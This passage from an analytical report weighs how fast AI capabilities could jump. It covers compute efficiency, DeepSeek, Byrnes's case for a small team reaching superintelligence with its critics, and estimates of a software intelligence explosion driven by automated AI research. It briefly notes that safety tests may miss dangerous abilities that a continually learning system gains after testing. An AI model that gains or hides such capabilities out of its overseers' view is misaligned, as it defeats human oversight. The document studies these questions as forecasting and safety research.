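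Together, the two effects let followers reach the leaders' old level without catching up. Suppose a leading laboratory can afford 10^27 FLOP and a smaller company 10^25. A hundredfold efficiency gain gives the smaller company the equivalent of 10^27, but the leader now has the equivalent of 10^29. New capabilities, including dangerous ones, would therefore usually appear first at the laboratories with the most compute and spread to others later. When a model first becomes good enough for some new use, its developer may have no competitors for a while.

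Pilz and colleagues assume, among other simplifications, that everyone gets the improvement at the same time and spends a constant amount. In practice, leaders widen their lead by raising their spending faster than others and keeping some methods secret. They can also narrow it by publishing a model's parameters.

An efficiency gain that grows with scale adds to the lead of the laboratories with the most compute. If the gain grows as C^0.33, where C is compute, as estimated for the transformer, a laboratory with 100 times more compute gets a gain 4.6 times larger.

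A ceiling on performance has the opposite effect. Classifiers have recognized handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so more efficient training can't help the leaders much, and everyone else can catch up. A shortage of text could have a similar effect. If compute efficiency rose a thousandfold but data efficiency didn't improve, the one-gigawatt site could use only a 280-fold gain, while a developer with a hundredth of the site's compute could use the full gain. The leader's hundredfold advantage would shrink to about 28-fold.

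### DeepSeek as a test

The Chinese company DeepSeek tested these ideas at a modest scale with two models, released in December 2024 and January 2025. DeepSeek-V3 took about a tenth as many chip-hours to train as Llama 3.1 405B, which had come out five months earlier, and scored 4 points higher on the ECI. But Llama was easy to beat. Anthropic's best model at the time scored slightly higher than V3, and since Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish their chip-hours, outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek was more efficient.

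DeepSeek's release of R1 had a strong effect on access. In December 2024, only OpenAI offered reasoning at about the level of o1. Five weeks later, anyone with enough chips could download R1 and run it. Other developers could also read how DeepSeek had trained it and use the same techniques.

The leaders still kept their advantage. The best score on the ECI rose from 143 for o1 to 147 for o3 in April 2025 and 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. The rise was almost linear, with no visible break after DeepSeek's releases. DeepSeek's newest model was 3 points behind the best score in January 2025, 12 in April 2026 and 7 in August 2026. Open models as a group trailed by about four months in mid-2026, and Epoch AI found that this gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

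Spending kept growing after January 2025, although it should have slowed if more efficient training reduced the need for hardware. The four biggest spenders invested 84% more in 2025 than in 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2025, as it had in 2024. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites a St. Louis Fed estimate that AI investment added about one percentage point to American economic growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

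Companies had planned some of this spending before DeepSeek's releases, so the episode doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase. But a roughly tenfold efficiency gain, which every competitor could study and copy, left the demand for chips and the pace of frontier progress much as they were. The episode is weaker evidence about a gain of a thousandfold or more, or one that a single developer kept secret.

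## Judging whether a small group could make the jump suddenly

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Steven Byrnes predicts a gain far larger than DeepSeek's. He expects a small team working on a new paradigm to go from obscure toy results to superintelligence within two years. He defines superintelligence as AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. His argument has six steps, and he doesn't defend all of them.

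| Step | What Byrnes claims | How he supports it |
|---|---|---|
| A better method exists | The human cortex runs a fairly simple learning method that nobody has discovered | Argues for it |
| Language models lack it | They will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them | Explains why he expects a ceiling, but declines to argue the point |
| Training compute | One gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch | Offers it as a guess and refers to an older post |
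| Research effort | 0 to 30 person-years from the first impressive result to superintelligence | Argues that it is small, but guesses the number |
| Calendar time | 0 to 2 years for the same distance | Infers it from the low compute and low research effort |
| Self-improvement | The jump doesn't need AI that improves itself | Argues for it |

### Why Byrnes expects so little work

Byrnes describes the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as 100 million copies of roughly one small circuit, which start out random and learn nearly everything they do. With this one design, barely changed since they lived on the African savannah, people invented farming, science and computers. A person can learn industrial design without anyone redesigning their brain. Byrnes expects a single AI design to pick up new work in the same way, without the expert examples and practice tasks that developers now buy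 for each skill.

Such a method may still be hard to find. Byrnes himself notes that decades of work and billions of dollars haven't been enough.

His estimate of the research effort depends on a difference between language models and brain-like learners. Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but gives them little guidance beyond what people already know. A brain-like learner doesn't have this shortcut. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as happened with Nicaraguan Sign Language, while a language model trained on no grammatical text would never produce grammatical text.

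Byrnes concludes that a brain-like learner would have to solve nearly all the hard problems before it could do anything impressive. In his view, any obstacle to superintelligence would already have stopped it from using language or doing intellectual work that language models can't. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. He says it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it well past that.

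The 30 person-years therefore cover only the last stretch, which starts when the new method first does something important that language models can't, and exclude the obscure years before that. A team of 15 would finish this work in two years. In the scenario forecast *AI 2027*, AI systems and people do millions of person-years of research to cover the same stretch.

The compute estimate is the weakest step. Byrnes expects training to take 1,000 times less compute than developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so that would be about 2 × 10^22. He expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish a run in a couple of weeks. These figures are consistent, since ten H100s at peak speed do 1.2 × 10^22 operations in two weeks at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit. Renting them for that long would cost $5,000 to $10,000. But 2 × 10^22 FLOP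 is one-fiftieth of what Carlsmith's middle estimate implies a brain uses while growing up, and close to the bottom of his range.

Byrnes's scenario doesn't require AI self-improvement, because developers could enlarge a human-level system, speed it up and run a million cooperating copies, which he already counts as superintelligence. In Bostrom's formula, recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving the system) would be low throughout, so progress would be fast even without more effort. AI systems doing AI research would only shorten the last part.

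### What would follow if he is right

Present limits on chips, memory, power and money wouldn't hold the new method back. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 could be divided into two million sets of ten. A research group wouldn't need a new data centre or paying customers, so it would have little reason to release early versions. Byrnes expects superintelligence to appear in a world much like today's, while its developers are still testing.

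Byrnes thinks that tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence once the method was known, so it would help governments only slightly to know where the big data centres are and what they run. The important research would use toy models, and anyone could download the papers and code. He considers regulating this research hopeless, and points out that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, which spread anyway before the courts struck the rule down. He also worries that campaigns against language models help the researchers who want to replace those models, because the researchers can present their work as the safer alternative.

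Safety tests would be less reliable too. A system that keeps learning might fail a dangerous task during the test and work out how to do it later. A careful developer could slow down, but only if it had a long lead and kept the method secret. Byrnes thinks the delay would last months rather than years.

The small group might not keep its advantage. Pilz and colleagues' argument about cheaper training also applies here. A developer with 100,000 times more chips could do more with the method as soon as it learned of it. The group would stay ahead only if it kept the method secret or finished before anyone copied it. Byrnes expects much of the work leading up to the breakthrough to be public, so the group's lead would depend heavily on nobody else taking that work seriously.

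### Christiano's case for gradual change

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case against a sudden jump in his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build than the finished one. If many people are trying to build powerful AI, somebody will build a worse but still valuable version first, and the economy will already be changing quickly when superintelligence arrives. Christiano therefore predicted that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year.

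Competition strengthens the argument. In a field with plenty of money and talent, people look hard for large gains because each one is worth a fortune, so a thousandfold gain should not go undiscovered for long.

In the written exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and had long expected a small team to build superintelligence, commented on Christiano's essay passage by passage. One passage shows that they mainly disagree about the years before superintelligence, rather than what happens afterwards. Christiano had written that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because useful AI would arrive earlier and speed everything up. Yudkowsky called this framing disingenuous. He replied that people who expect a slow takeoff may put AI's large effects earlier relative to superintelligence, but they usually put them later relative to 2021.

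For language models, events since then have mostly followed Christiano's account. Capital spending on AI is approaching 1% of world output before anyone has built superintelligence. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research who wrote the longest reply to Byrnes, thinks this should shift the odds towards a slower takeoff by a factor of about two. The shift is modest because Yudkowsky's theory implied almost nothing about investment, though Yudkowsky himself had expected AI to have little economic effect before superintelligence. Byrnes can accept all this because his argument is about a paradigm few people have invested in.

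Byrnes also concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be extremely profitable. His counterexamples are wheeled suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. He adds that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, could still turn out to have an elegant proof, though nobody has found a proof despite a million-dollar prize.

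The chain reaction is his best example because it depended on a missing piece of physics, just as a new paradigm may depend on a missing idea. The suitcases and baseball bats are much less convincing, since nobody was spending billions of dollars a year on improving them.

Greenblatt gives a better reason why the field might have missed something. He puts the compute a person uses in a lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost around $30,000 by 2030. If a brain-like method needs about that much, until recently few researchers could have afforded many full-scale trials, so their failure to find it so far is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist.

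### Whether an early version would need a large data centre

In his comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt accepts that a much better paradigm may exist but doubts it would arrive nearly complete. He points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet developers took many years to get from that core idea to today's systems.

Byrnes challenged anyone who expects gradual change to name a bottleneck that would let the new method do impressive things but still hold it below superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. Greenblatt's answer is compute efficiency. The first version might need 1,000 times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and researchers would then need time to improve it.

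How much this handicap matters depends on the starting estimate of training compute. By Byrnes's estimate, a version 1,000 times less efficient would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as much as GPT-4. At the prices and 25% utilisation used earlier, that would cost about $33 to $67 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford but a few people in a basement couldn't. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, such a version would take 10^27 FLOP, about twice Grok 4's training compute. Removing the handicap would take more than six years if methods improved threefold a year, or three years if they improved tenfold.

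Byrnes expects researchers to fix the efficiency problem before anyone notices the method. He argues that nobody would run a training job for a year if a few months of engineering could make it much faster, and that people already work on running such algorithms efficiently at the toy stage. This is plausible for slow software, but less so for problems that show up only at larger scale.

### How far apart human and superhuman levels are

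A system might also take a long time to go from the level of a skilled person to far above the best. Chess and Go programs took many years. AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version of AlphaZero, fits Byrnes's view better. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, it went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat above the best. Greenblatt warns that progress within a single run can make the gap look smaller than it is, and instead estimates the extra compute needed to cross it.

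Greenblatt measures skill in standard deviations (SD), the usual unit for distance from the average. A skilled Go player is about 2 SD above the average player, and a strongly superhuman program is about 7.5 SD above. He estimates that the self-taught Go programs gained 2 to 4 SD for each tenfold increase in compute, but he expects AI systems that match top human experts to gain only about 1.2 SD. The table applies these rates to a system that reaches the skilled level after two weeks on ten H100s.

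| Gain per tenfold increase in compute | Extra compute for 5.5 SD | H100s for a two-week run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 SD | 24 times | 240 | $0.1–0.2 million |
| 2 SD | 560 times | 5,600 | $3–6 million |
| 1.2 SD | 38,000 times | 380,000 | $190–380 million |

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each have more than 380,000 H100-equivalents. If Byrnes is right about the starting point, a leading developer could make the whole jump on machines it already owns, even at Greenblatt's lowest rate. A small group could do so only if the returns were about as steep as in Go. Greenblatt's objection therefore weakens the claim that a small group would make the jump more than it weakens the claim that the jump would be sudden.

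Greenblatt puts about a 3% chance on a team with fewer than 32 H100-equivalents going from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. This is stricter than Byrnes's prediction, which allows up to two years. Greenblatt puts about a 10% chance on a jump from any source that is worth at least two years of progress and happens before AI can fully automate AI research.

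### Whether developers could mix it with language models

Greenblatt's other main objection is that developers could combine the two paradigms. They could attach an early brain-like learner to a language model, or give the learner 10^26 FLOP of imitation training on the best human data. Either hybrid would be useful sooner than the brain-like learner alone, so its improvements would add to the existing trend and the jump would be smaller.

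Byrnes answers that imitation would hinder learning. Suppose Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand, and she asks what he means. She would learn less if she automatically repeated his words whenever the same situation came up, even though predicting what he would say is useful to her.

Greenblatt replies that language models don't simply copy either, because training on miscellaneous code makes them better at many other tasks. He thinks developers only have to find some way to get value from human examples, and that it doesn't matter how the brain uses them.

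Greenblatt's argument is stronger here, because one successful combination of methods would be enough to make the change more gradual, while Byrnes's argument requires every combination to fail. Developers have also combined methods before. They combined state-space layers with attention, and they added reinforcement learning to models that had learned by imitation. But these methods all run on similar networks, so the examples are limited evidence about a very different kind of learner.

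Byrnes can reply that a mixture no better than a language model doesn't count, because his 30 person-years begin only when the new method does something language models can't. In a February 2026 interview, he agreed with a comparison of language models to aeroplanes and the next paradigm to a rocket. Inventing a heat-resistant tile is real progress towards a rocket, but it doesn't improve any aeroplane. Similarly, research on a new paradigm could advance for years without helping language models, and most developers would ignore it.

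His comparison with Go supports his case less well. He likens language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the new paradigm to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that, on this analogy, language models would first automate a large part of human work, and the new paradigm would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources. That change would be fast, but it would not come from a small group with ten chips.

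### Whether the brain's method is simple

Greenblatt thinks the brain is far more complex than a language model, even counting only the parts that learn. Another commenter argues that because evolution works by small changes that each have to be useful, the brain's learning method might consist of, say, 20 separate innovations, and a system with only some of them would already be useful. It might match an unskilled person, or work well but cost a lot to run. Researchers would have to find the remaining innovations one by one.

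The same commenter concedes that one innovation could still provide most of the value. Another reader adds that researchers may discover the parts in a different order than evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine from cruder machines that worked, but someone copying a modern engine piece by piece might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place.

Byrnes replies that most of the brain's complexity is irrelevant to building AI, such as its instructions for which muscles to contract when vomiting. The genome also limits how complicated the method can be. One commenter objected that machinery elsewhere in the cell might hold part of the design, but Byrnes answered that the genome specifies that machinery too.

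As for the separate innovations, he agrees that a brain-like system will work badly before it works well. He expects the bad versions to be worse than language models, and so to be ignored. This is consistent, but it assumes the valuable parts come together late. The limit set by the genome doesn't establish that, because the genome has ample room for 20 innovations.

Another objection is that the cortex may have no secrets left for machine learning to find. One commenter cites Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, as saying that the field has already discovered many of them. The commenter also notes that several quite different architectures match the transformer without clearly beating it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that the bottleneck could be common to the whole approach, so a different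 approach might avoid it.

A commenter who has modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, also thinks that the cortex does roughly what a transformer does. He suspects that language models lack something like the brain's deeper structures, and that developers could add it. If he is right, the addition would improve existing language models, and the companies that already build them would get it. Byrnes thinks those companies already know about the useful things the brain does outside the cortex, such as learning from reward.

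### How the premises look in 2026

Byrnes wrote in 2025 that language models would never carry out ambitious projects on their own, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue. He expected them to remain research tools, like search engines and code editors.

By early 2026, that category looked too narrow. The interviewer, an experienced programmer, described coding agents that took a few lines of instruction and finished in half an hour what would have taken him a weekend. Byrnes hadn't tried one but accepted the reports. He said he had never had a firm forecast, but if forced to make one earlier, he would probably have underestimated what the models could now do. He also gave up his old prediction that language models would "plateau", because they keep improving at many things.

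Byrnes now makes the narrower claim that language models do well on work that resembles their training data, which covers far more than he once thought, but struggle to spend months building new ideas on other new ideas. He thinks this is because a model at work keeps new ideas only in its prompt, not in its parameters. People invented mathematics and science over thousands of years without outside help, and he doubts that millions of language models isolated for as long could do the same.

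A commenter on a related post objects that no single person did that either. Each generation taught the next, and developers could likewise train each new model on what the previous one had learned. Byrnes expects models trained this way to learn earlier mistakes as facts and get worse over time. Another commenter replies that this is a danger of training on unchecked output, and that training on results confirmed by experiments or reviewers is different. Checking is easiest in mathematics and programming, so models are most likely to get past Byrnes's limit there first.

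The growth of reinforcement learning (RL) also challenges Byrnes's account. If xAI's chart is right, Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pre-training, which makes it harder to say that models get their power from imitation. Byrnes replies with Ord's point that RL gives a model far less information than pre-training for the same compute. He cites a finding that when an RL-trained model solves a problem on the first try, the same model before RL usually solves it within about 1,000 tries. Choosing one attempt out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, far less than pre-training needs to turn a random network into one that can write. He isn't sure how far to trust such papers, because researchers outside the leading companies may not know the best methods.

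This defence is reasonable for a single problem, but over a long project a small gain at each step can determine whether an agent finishes. The models of late 2026 are also stronger than those Byrnes was discussing, by about 10 ECI points at the recent rate of improvement.

The work of the small teams behind HRM, TRM and BDH-CQ bears on another premise, that a promising new method would go unnoticed. Outsiders analyzed HRM and TRM in detail in the year they came out, and investors are already funding Flapping Airplanes. None of these projects is the brain-like learner that Byrnes has in mind. But people now look closely at small models with surprising scores, so it is harder for an impressive result to stay obscure, at least if its authors publish it.

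### What would settle the disagreement

| Question | Byrnes's view | His critics' view | Observation that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can language models build on their own new ideas? | Not for long | Perhaps, though Greenblatt's case doesn't depend on it | A model develops a new field over months, without people correcting it |
| Is a partly finished method useful? | Only when it is nearly complete | Yes, at a higher cost | A new kind of learner does valuable work that language models can't, but stays below human experts after hundreds of person-years of research |
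| Can developers mix it with language models? | Imitation would hold it back | Yes, which smooths the change | In an equal comparison, a part from the new method makes a language model much better |
| How much compute does the first impressive version need? | About 10^22 FLOP | Perhaps 1,000 times more than a human lifetime | The training compute of the first system that learns new jobs as people do |
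| Is the brain's method simple? | Yes, apart from details that AI doesn't need | It may combine many innovations | A working model of the cortex, from which researchers remove one part at a time |

The most important question is whether partly finished methods are useful. If they are, companies will invest in them and large developers will scale them up, so the jump won't surprise everyone or be confined to a small group. If they aren't, Byrnes's short timescale could hold even if his compute estimate is 1,000 times too low, although the team would then need tens of millions of dollars.

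In the interview, Byrnes suggested a test of language models that someone could run soon. He imagined spending a year inventing a complicated programming language, based on unfamiliar ideas, without putting any of it online. He guessed that a coding agent would use the language less well than he would. If an agent given only the manual did as well as the inventor on large programs, that would be strong evidence against his narrower claim about new ideas.

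Clear evidence for Byrnes's view would come late, though evidence against it could appear in any year. By his account, the new method would first produce impressive results no more than two years before superintelligence, and a single training run might take it from unimpressive results to superintelligence within a week. The absence of impressive brain-like AI today therefore counts only slightly against his view. Small experiments could give an earlier warning, for example if a new learning algorithm mastered grammar as well as a child does, from as much language as a child hears, and kept improving with more compute.

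## Judging whether AI systems could find the architecture themselves

AI systems might find a better learning method before any group of people does. Byrnes thinks a sudden jump could happen without their help, but leading developers are trying to automate AI research anyway, and a more efficient learner would be one of the most valuable things for automated researchers to find. The process would work like this:

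1. AI systems propose changes to the current method, write the code and run experiments.
2. Some of the changes reduce the compute needed to train a model or to run it.
3. The developer uses the savings to train better AI researchers or to run more copies of them.
4. This larger or more capable workforce finds the next improvement, and the cycle repeats.

If progress keeps accelerating in this way with little new hardware, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Each round of improvement can be quick because a developer can use better software almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

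*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading developers now employ thousands. But the estimate assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need no more compute to run than today's models. If each one needed as much compute as a brain, the number would fall to the 100,000 calculated earlier.

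### When progress speeds up and when it fades

A larger workforce doesn't guarantee acceleration, because improvements also get harder to find. Forecasters summarise the balance between these two effects in a number called r. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, defines r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much AI work a developer gets from a fixed set of chips.

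Suppose AI systems do all the research, so that each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. If r is 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. With twice the workforce, that takes 1.41/2, or 0.71, times as long. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research, so it takes twice as long even with twice the workforce. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the last.

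The table assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues give as the recent pace of software improvement alone.

| r | Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Time needed, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | About 380 years |
| 0.7 | 2.7 times | 1.35 times | 20 years |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 3.8 years |
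| 1.4 | 1.6 times | 0.82 times | 1.8 years |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.71 times | 1.2 years |

So a fairly small difference in r separates a sudden jump from a slowdown. The first doubling could take less than 4.5 months if automation greatly enlarged the workforce at the start. r must eventually fall below 1, because physics limits how efficient a computation can be.

The main published estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI. According to Chan and colleagues, Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade. Ho and Whitfill measured research input by counting the people who published papers in each subfield, which leaves out anyone in a neighbouring field whose work helped.

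Averaging these results, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. Their calculation implies that doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of discovery 2.6-fold, which is hard to reconcile with their own warning that researchers duplicate each other's work. If doubling the workforce only doubled the rate of discovery, the same r would still give a tenfold acceleration, but after about 23 months instead of 17.

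*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower estimate. It reports that efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research effort has also tripled, which gives a return of about 1. Research effort here includes chips for experiments as well as staff, but in a software intelligence explosion only the AI workforce would grow quickly. If staff and chips each contribute in proportion to their cost, a return of 1 to both together means a return below 1 to research labour alone.

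In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

### Whether research can speed up without more chips

Developers spend most of their research compute on experiments. A million AI systems doing research with the same chips as before might be unable to test most of their ideas. How much they would help find a new architecture depends on whether careful thinking can replace experiments.

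*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This elasticity measures how far a company shifts from one input to the other when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and extra researchers can make up for missing chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of chips eventually limits progress even if more researchers are added.

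| | Counting all research compute | Counting experiments near the size of the largest training run |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated elasticity | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| What it implies | Extra researchers can replace chips | Extra researchers are useless without more large experiments |
| Whether an explosion is plausible | Yes, if r is above 1 | Only if human researchers alone could also set one off |

The results differ because training runs have grown so much. Compute got cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, which suggests that compute and labor are substitutes. But an experiment near the size of the largest run became more expensive relative to wages, and companies still spent a growing share on such experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. The elasticity estimated for these large experiments is negative, which is impossible in the model,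 but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Neither result is strong. The data are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending suggests that the company spent about nine times as much on experiments as on final training runs. The difference may partly come from how the categories are defined. A constant error wouldn't change the elasticities, but a ratio that changed over time would. An error in this assumption would affect the second estimate more, because the assumption determines how many large experiments each company could run.

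A few months before their paper, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already argued against the compute objection. It starts with what the objection implies. If labour and compute are complements, there is a maximum speed of progress that no number of researchers can exceed. Giving the two inputs equal weight, the standard economic formula produces these limits:

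| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0 | No faster |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.71 | About 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Economists have estimated about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which would allow only a sixfold acceleration. Forethought thinks AI research is different, for several reasons:

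- **Cheaper experiments.** When methods become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of skill.
- **Better researchers.** The manufacturing estimates cover adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.
- **Extreme extrapolation.** Economists typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing about twofold. An intelligence explosion would change it by several factors of ten.
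- **Other routes.** Researchers could learn more from small experiments, stop failing ones early or improve the software around a model. Only one route has to avoid the bottleneck.

A sceptic can answer the first point by saying that only large experiments matter. If a new architecture cuts the compute needed for every experiment to a tenth, and the developer uses the same gain to train a model that would previously have needed ten times as much compute, an experiment near that model's level needs as much compute as large experiments did before. Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI compute for ten years, so the world could run fewer and fewer large experiments, yet methods kept improving. This is decent evidence against an elasticity near zero. However, leading developers' own compute has grown faster than the world's, so the number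 of large experiments each could run may have fallen much less.

Forethought estimates a 10 to 40% chance that software improvements will multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year, even with a limited supply of chips. Effective training compute had been growing 15-fold a year, and at that rate the same increase would take more than four years.

Training time is a further limit, especially for new architectures. With r at 1.4, the third doubling would take about three months, slightly less than a 100-day training run. A developer can make an existing model cheaper to run, or improve it with further training, without starting again, but can't change its architecture so easily. Developers could still speed up the loop by using part of each efficiency gain to finish training sooner, but that would leave less of the gain for improving the model.

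### Gains that appear only at larger scale

The estimates of r come from years when training compute grew rapidly. Some of the improvements in those years, such as the transformer, helped much more at large scale, so part of the measured progress in methods happened only because developers kept adding compute. The same amount of research on a fixed stock of chips would produce fewer doublings, and r would be lower.

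Methods might improve more slowly without growth in compute, and Forethought concedes that this could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion. If they had improved half as fast, r would be half as large, and the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, all below 1. A reduction of this size is realistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Gundlach's team that pre-training methods improve by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at frontier scale. On a logarithmic scale, the first is 44% of the second, which would lower the estimates of r to between 0.5 and 0.8. But a developer in 2026 would hold its compute fixed at a very high level, where many gains that depend on scale are already available, so the true reduction may be smaller.

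Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a simple formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the methods and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until developers get more chips to increase T.

They also argue that history may be misleading, because researchers expected to have more compute each year and so mostly looked for methods that work at large scale. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of compute, which is what AI systems working with fixed hardware would look for. University researchers already look for such methods to some extent. The work on HRM and the data-efficiency contests shows that people can find useful improvements at small scale, but the compute savings that held up in fair comparisons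 were modest.

Automated researchers would also find it hard to recognise an architecture whose advantage grows with scale, because it can look worse than the old design in small tests. AI systems could fit curves to many small runs to predict how it would perform at larger scale, but somebody would still have to approve enough compute to check the prediction.

### Whether a shortage of data would stop the loop

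Automated researchers can reuse the same training text in every experiment, so they can improve methods without a growing supply of text. Forethought's 2026 essay on data identifies two other obstacles: models may understand new inventions poorly, and developers may run out of human experts who can improve the training data.

The first obstacle arises when a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Forethought expects the AI systems to be faster, more numerous and more knowledgeable than the researchers then, but still worse at learning from few examples. Much of their skill would come from the millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that people have written about transformers. No such material exists for an architecture that an AI system has just invented, and adding one paper about it to the training data wouldn't teach the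 next model to use it well.

Forethought calls the burden of making up for this the paradigm tax. AI systems could write many varied examples about the new method, but that takes compute, and models often learn less from text written by models than from human text. Developers could instead stick to changes that their AI systems already understand, but that would bias the search towards improving transformers rather than replacing them. The tax mostly disappears once AI systems learn as efficiently as people, so it is highest before they find the kind of architecture that would cause a sudden jump.

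The second obstacle is what Forethought calls the human-quality ceiling, the best data that developers can get from human experts or from things people have built. Up to that level, developers can improve data by filtering text, hiring specialists or having models rebuild existing software. Beyond it, AI systems have to create better examples than any they have seen. They can do this in RL whenever checking an answer is easier than finding it, or by thinking for a long time and training the next model on the result. Both methods take extra compute. Developers already seem close to the ceiling in some fields, and if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the ceiling probably has only a small effect.

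This obstacle also affects the estimates of r. If much of the measured progress in methods came from better data, as Millidge argues, r partly measures how quickly people could improve data that was still below the ceiling. AI systems working above that ceiling might get less from the same amount of research.

Forethought argues that both obstacles would slow the loop without stopping its acceleration, because they would slow every step by about the same proportion. For example, if r is 1.4, the first three doublings take 4.5, 3.7 and 3.0 months. If the obstacles make each doubling take 50% longer, they take 6.8, 5.5 and 4.5 months, so each is still shorter than the last. Forethought would be surprised if the obstacles more than doubled the length of the explosion.

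The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the handicap staying constant. At r = 1.4, acceleration would stop if the handicap grew by more than about 22% with each doubling. That could happen if each new method were stranger than the last and needed more examples to explain. The handicap could also shrink, since some of the new methods would improve learning itself. Forethought gives no data on which is more likely.

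### Whether a learning method would work outside the data centre

AI systems would develop the new learner mainly on digital tasks, such as programming and mathematics. Forethought expects it to work in other fields too, because learning methods transfer much better than trained networks do. AlphaZero's training method works for both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go. The transformer began as a design for text and now also processes images, sound and robot movements. Like Byrnes, Forethought also points to how widely human learning applies.

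These examples show that such transfer is possible, but they are all successes. TRM is a counterexample, since it did well on puzzles but badly on simple text tasks. AlphaZero needs exact rules and a clear winner, which most jobs don't have. A method can also work in a new field without being efficient there. Transformers, for example, can control robots, but they still need far more demonstrations than a person does.

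Forethought proposes a reasonable test in which researchers would develop the method on one group of tasks, try it on very different ones, such as a video game or specialist accounting software, and keep only versions that did well on both. Developers could also include some real-world tasks. They would be deliberately selecting for transfer, which evolution never did. This makes broad transfer likely for work on a computer. The evidence is weaker for laboratories, factories and other places where each trial is slow and expensive.

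### Whether a poor learner could invent a good one

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says the leading developers plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the sample efficiency problem. He asks whether systems that learn inefficiently can do this, and leaves the answer to a later essay.

His doubt is stronger for choosing research directions than for testing small changes. A model doesn't need to learn efficiently to test thousands of small changes. The data-efficiency contests have a clear score, so developers could train AI systems on that kind of problem with RL. Deciding which strange idea deserves months of work is much harder to practise, because researchers make few such decisions, the results come late, and failed projects leave few records. Current models therefore have fewer examples of this kind of skill than of others,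 even though they need more to learn it.

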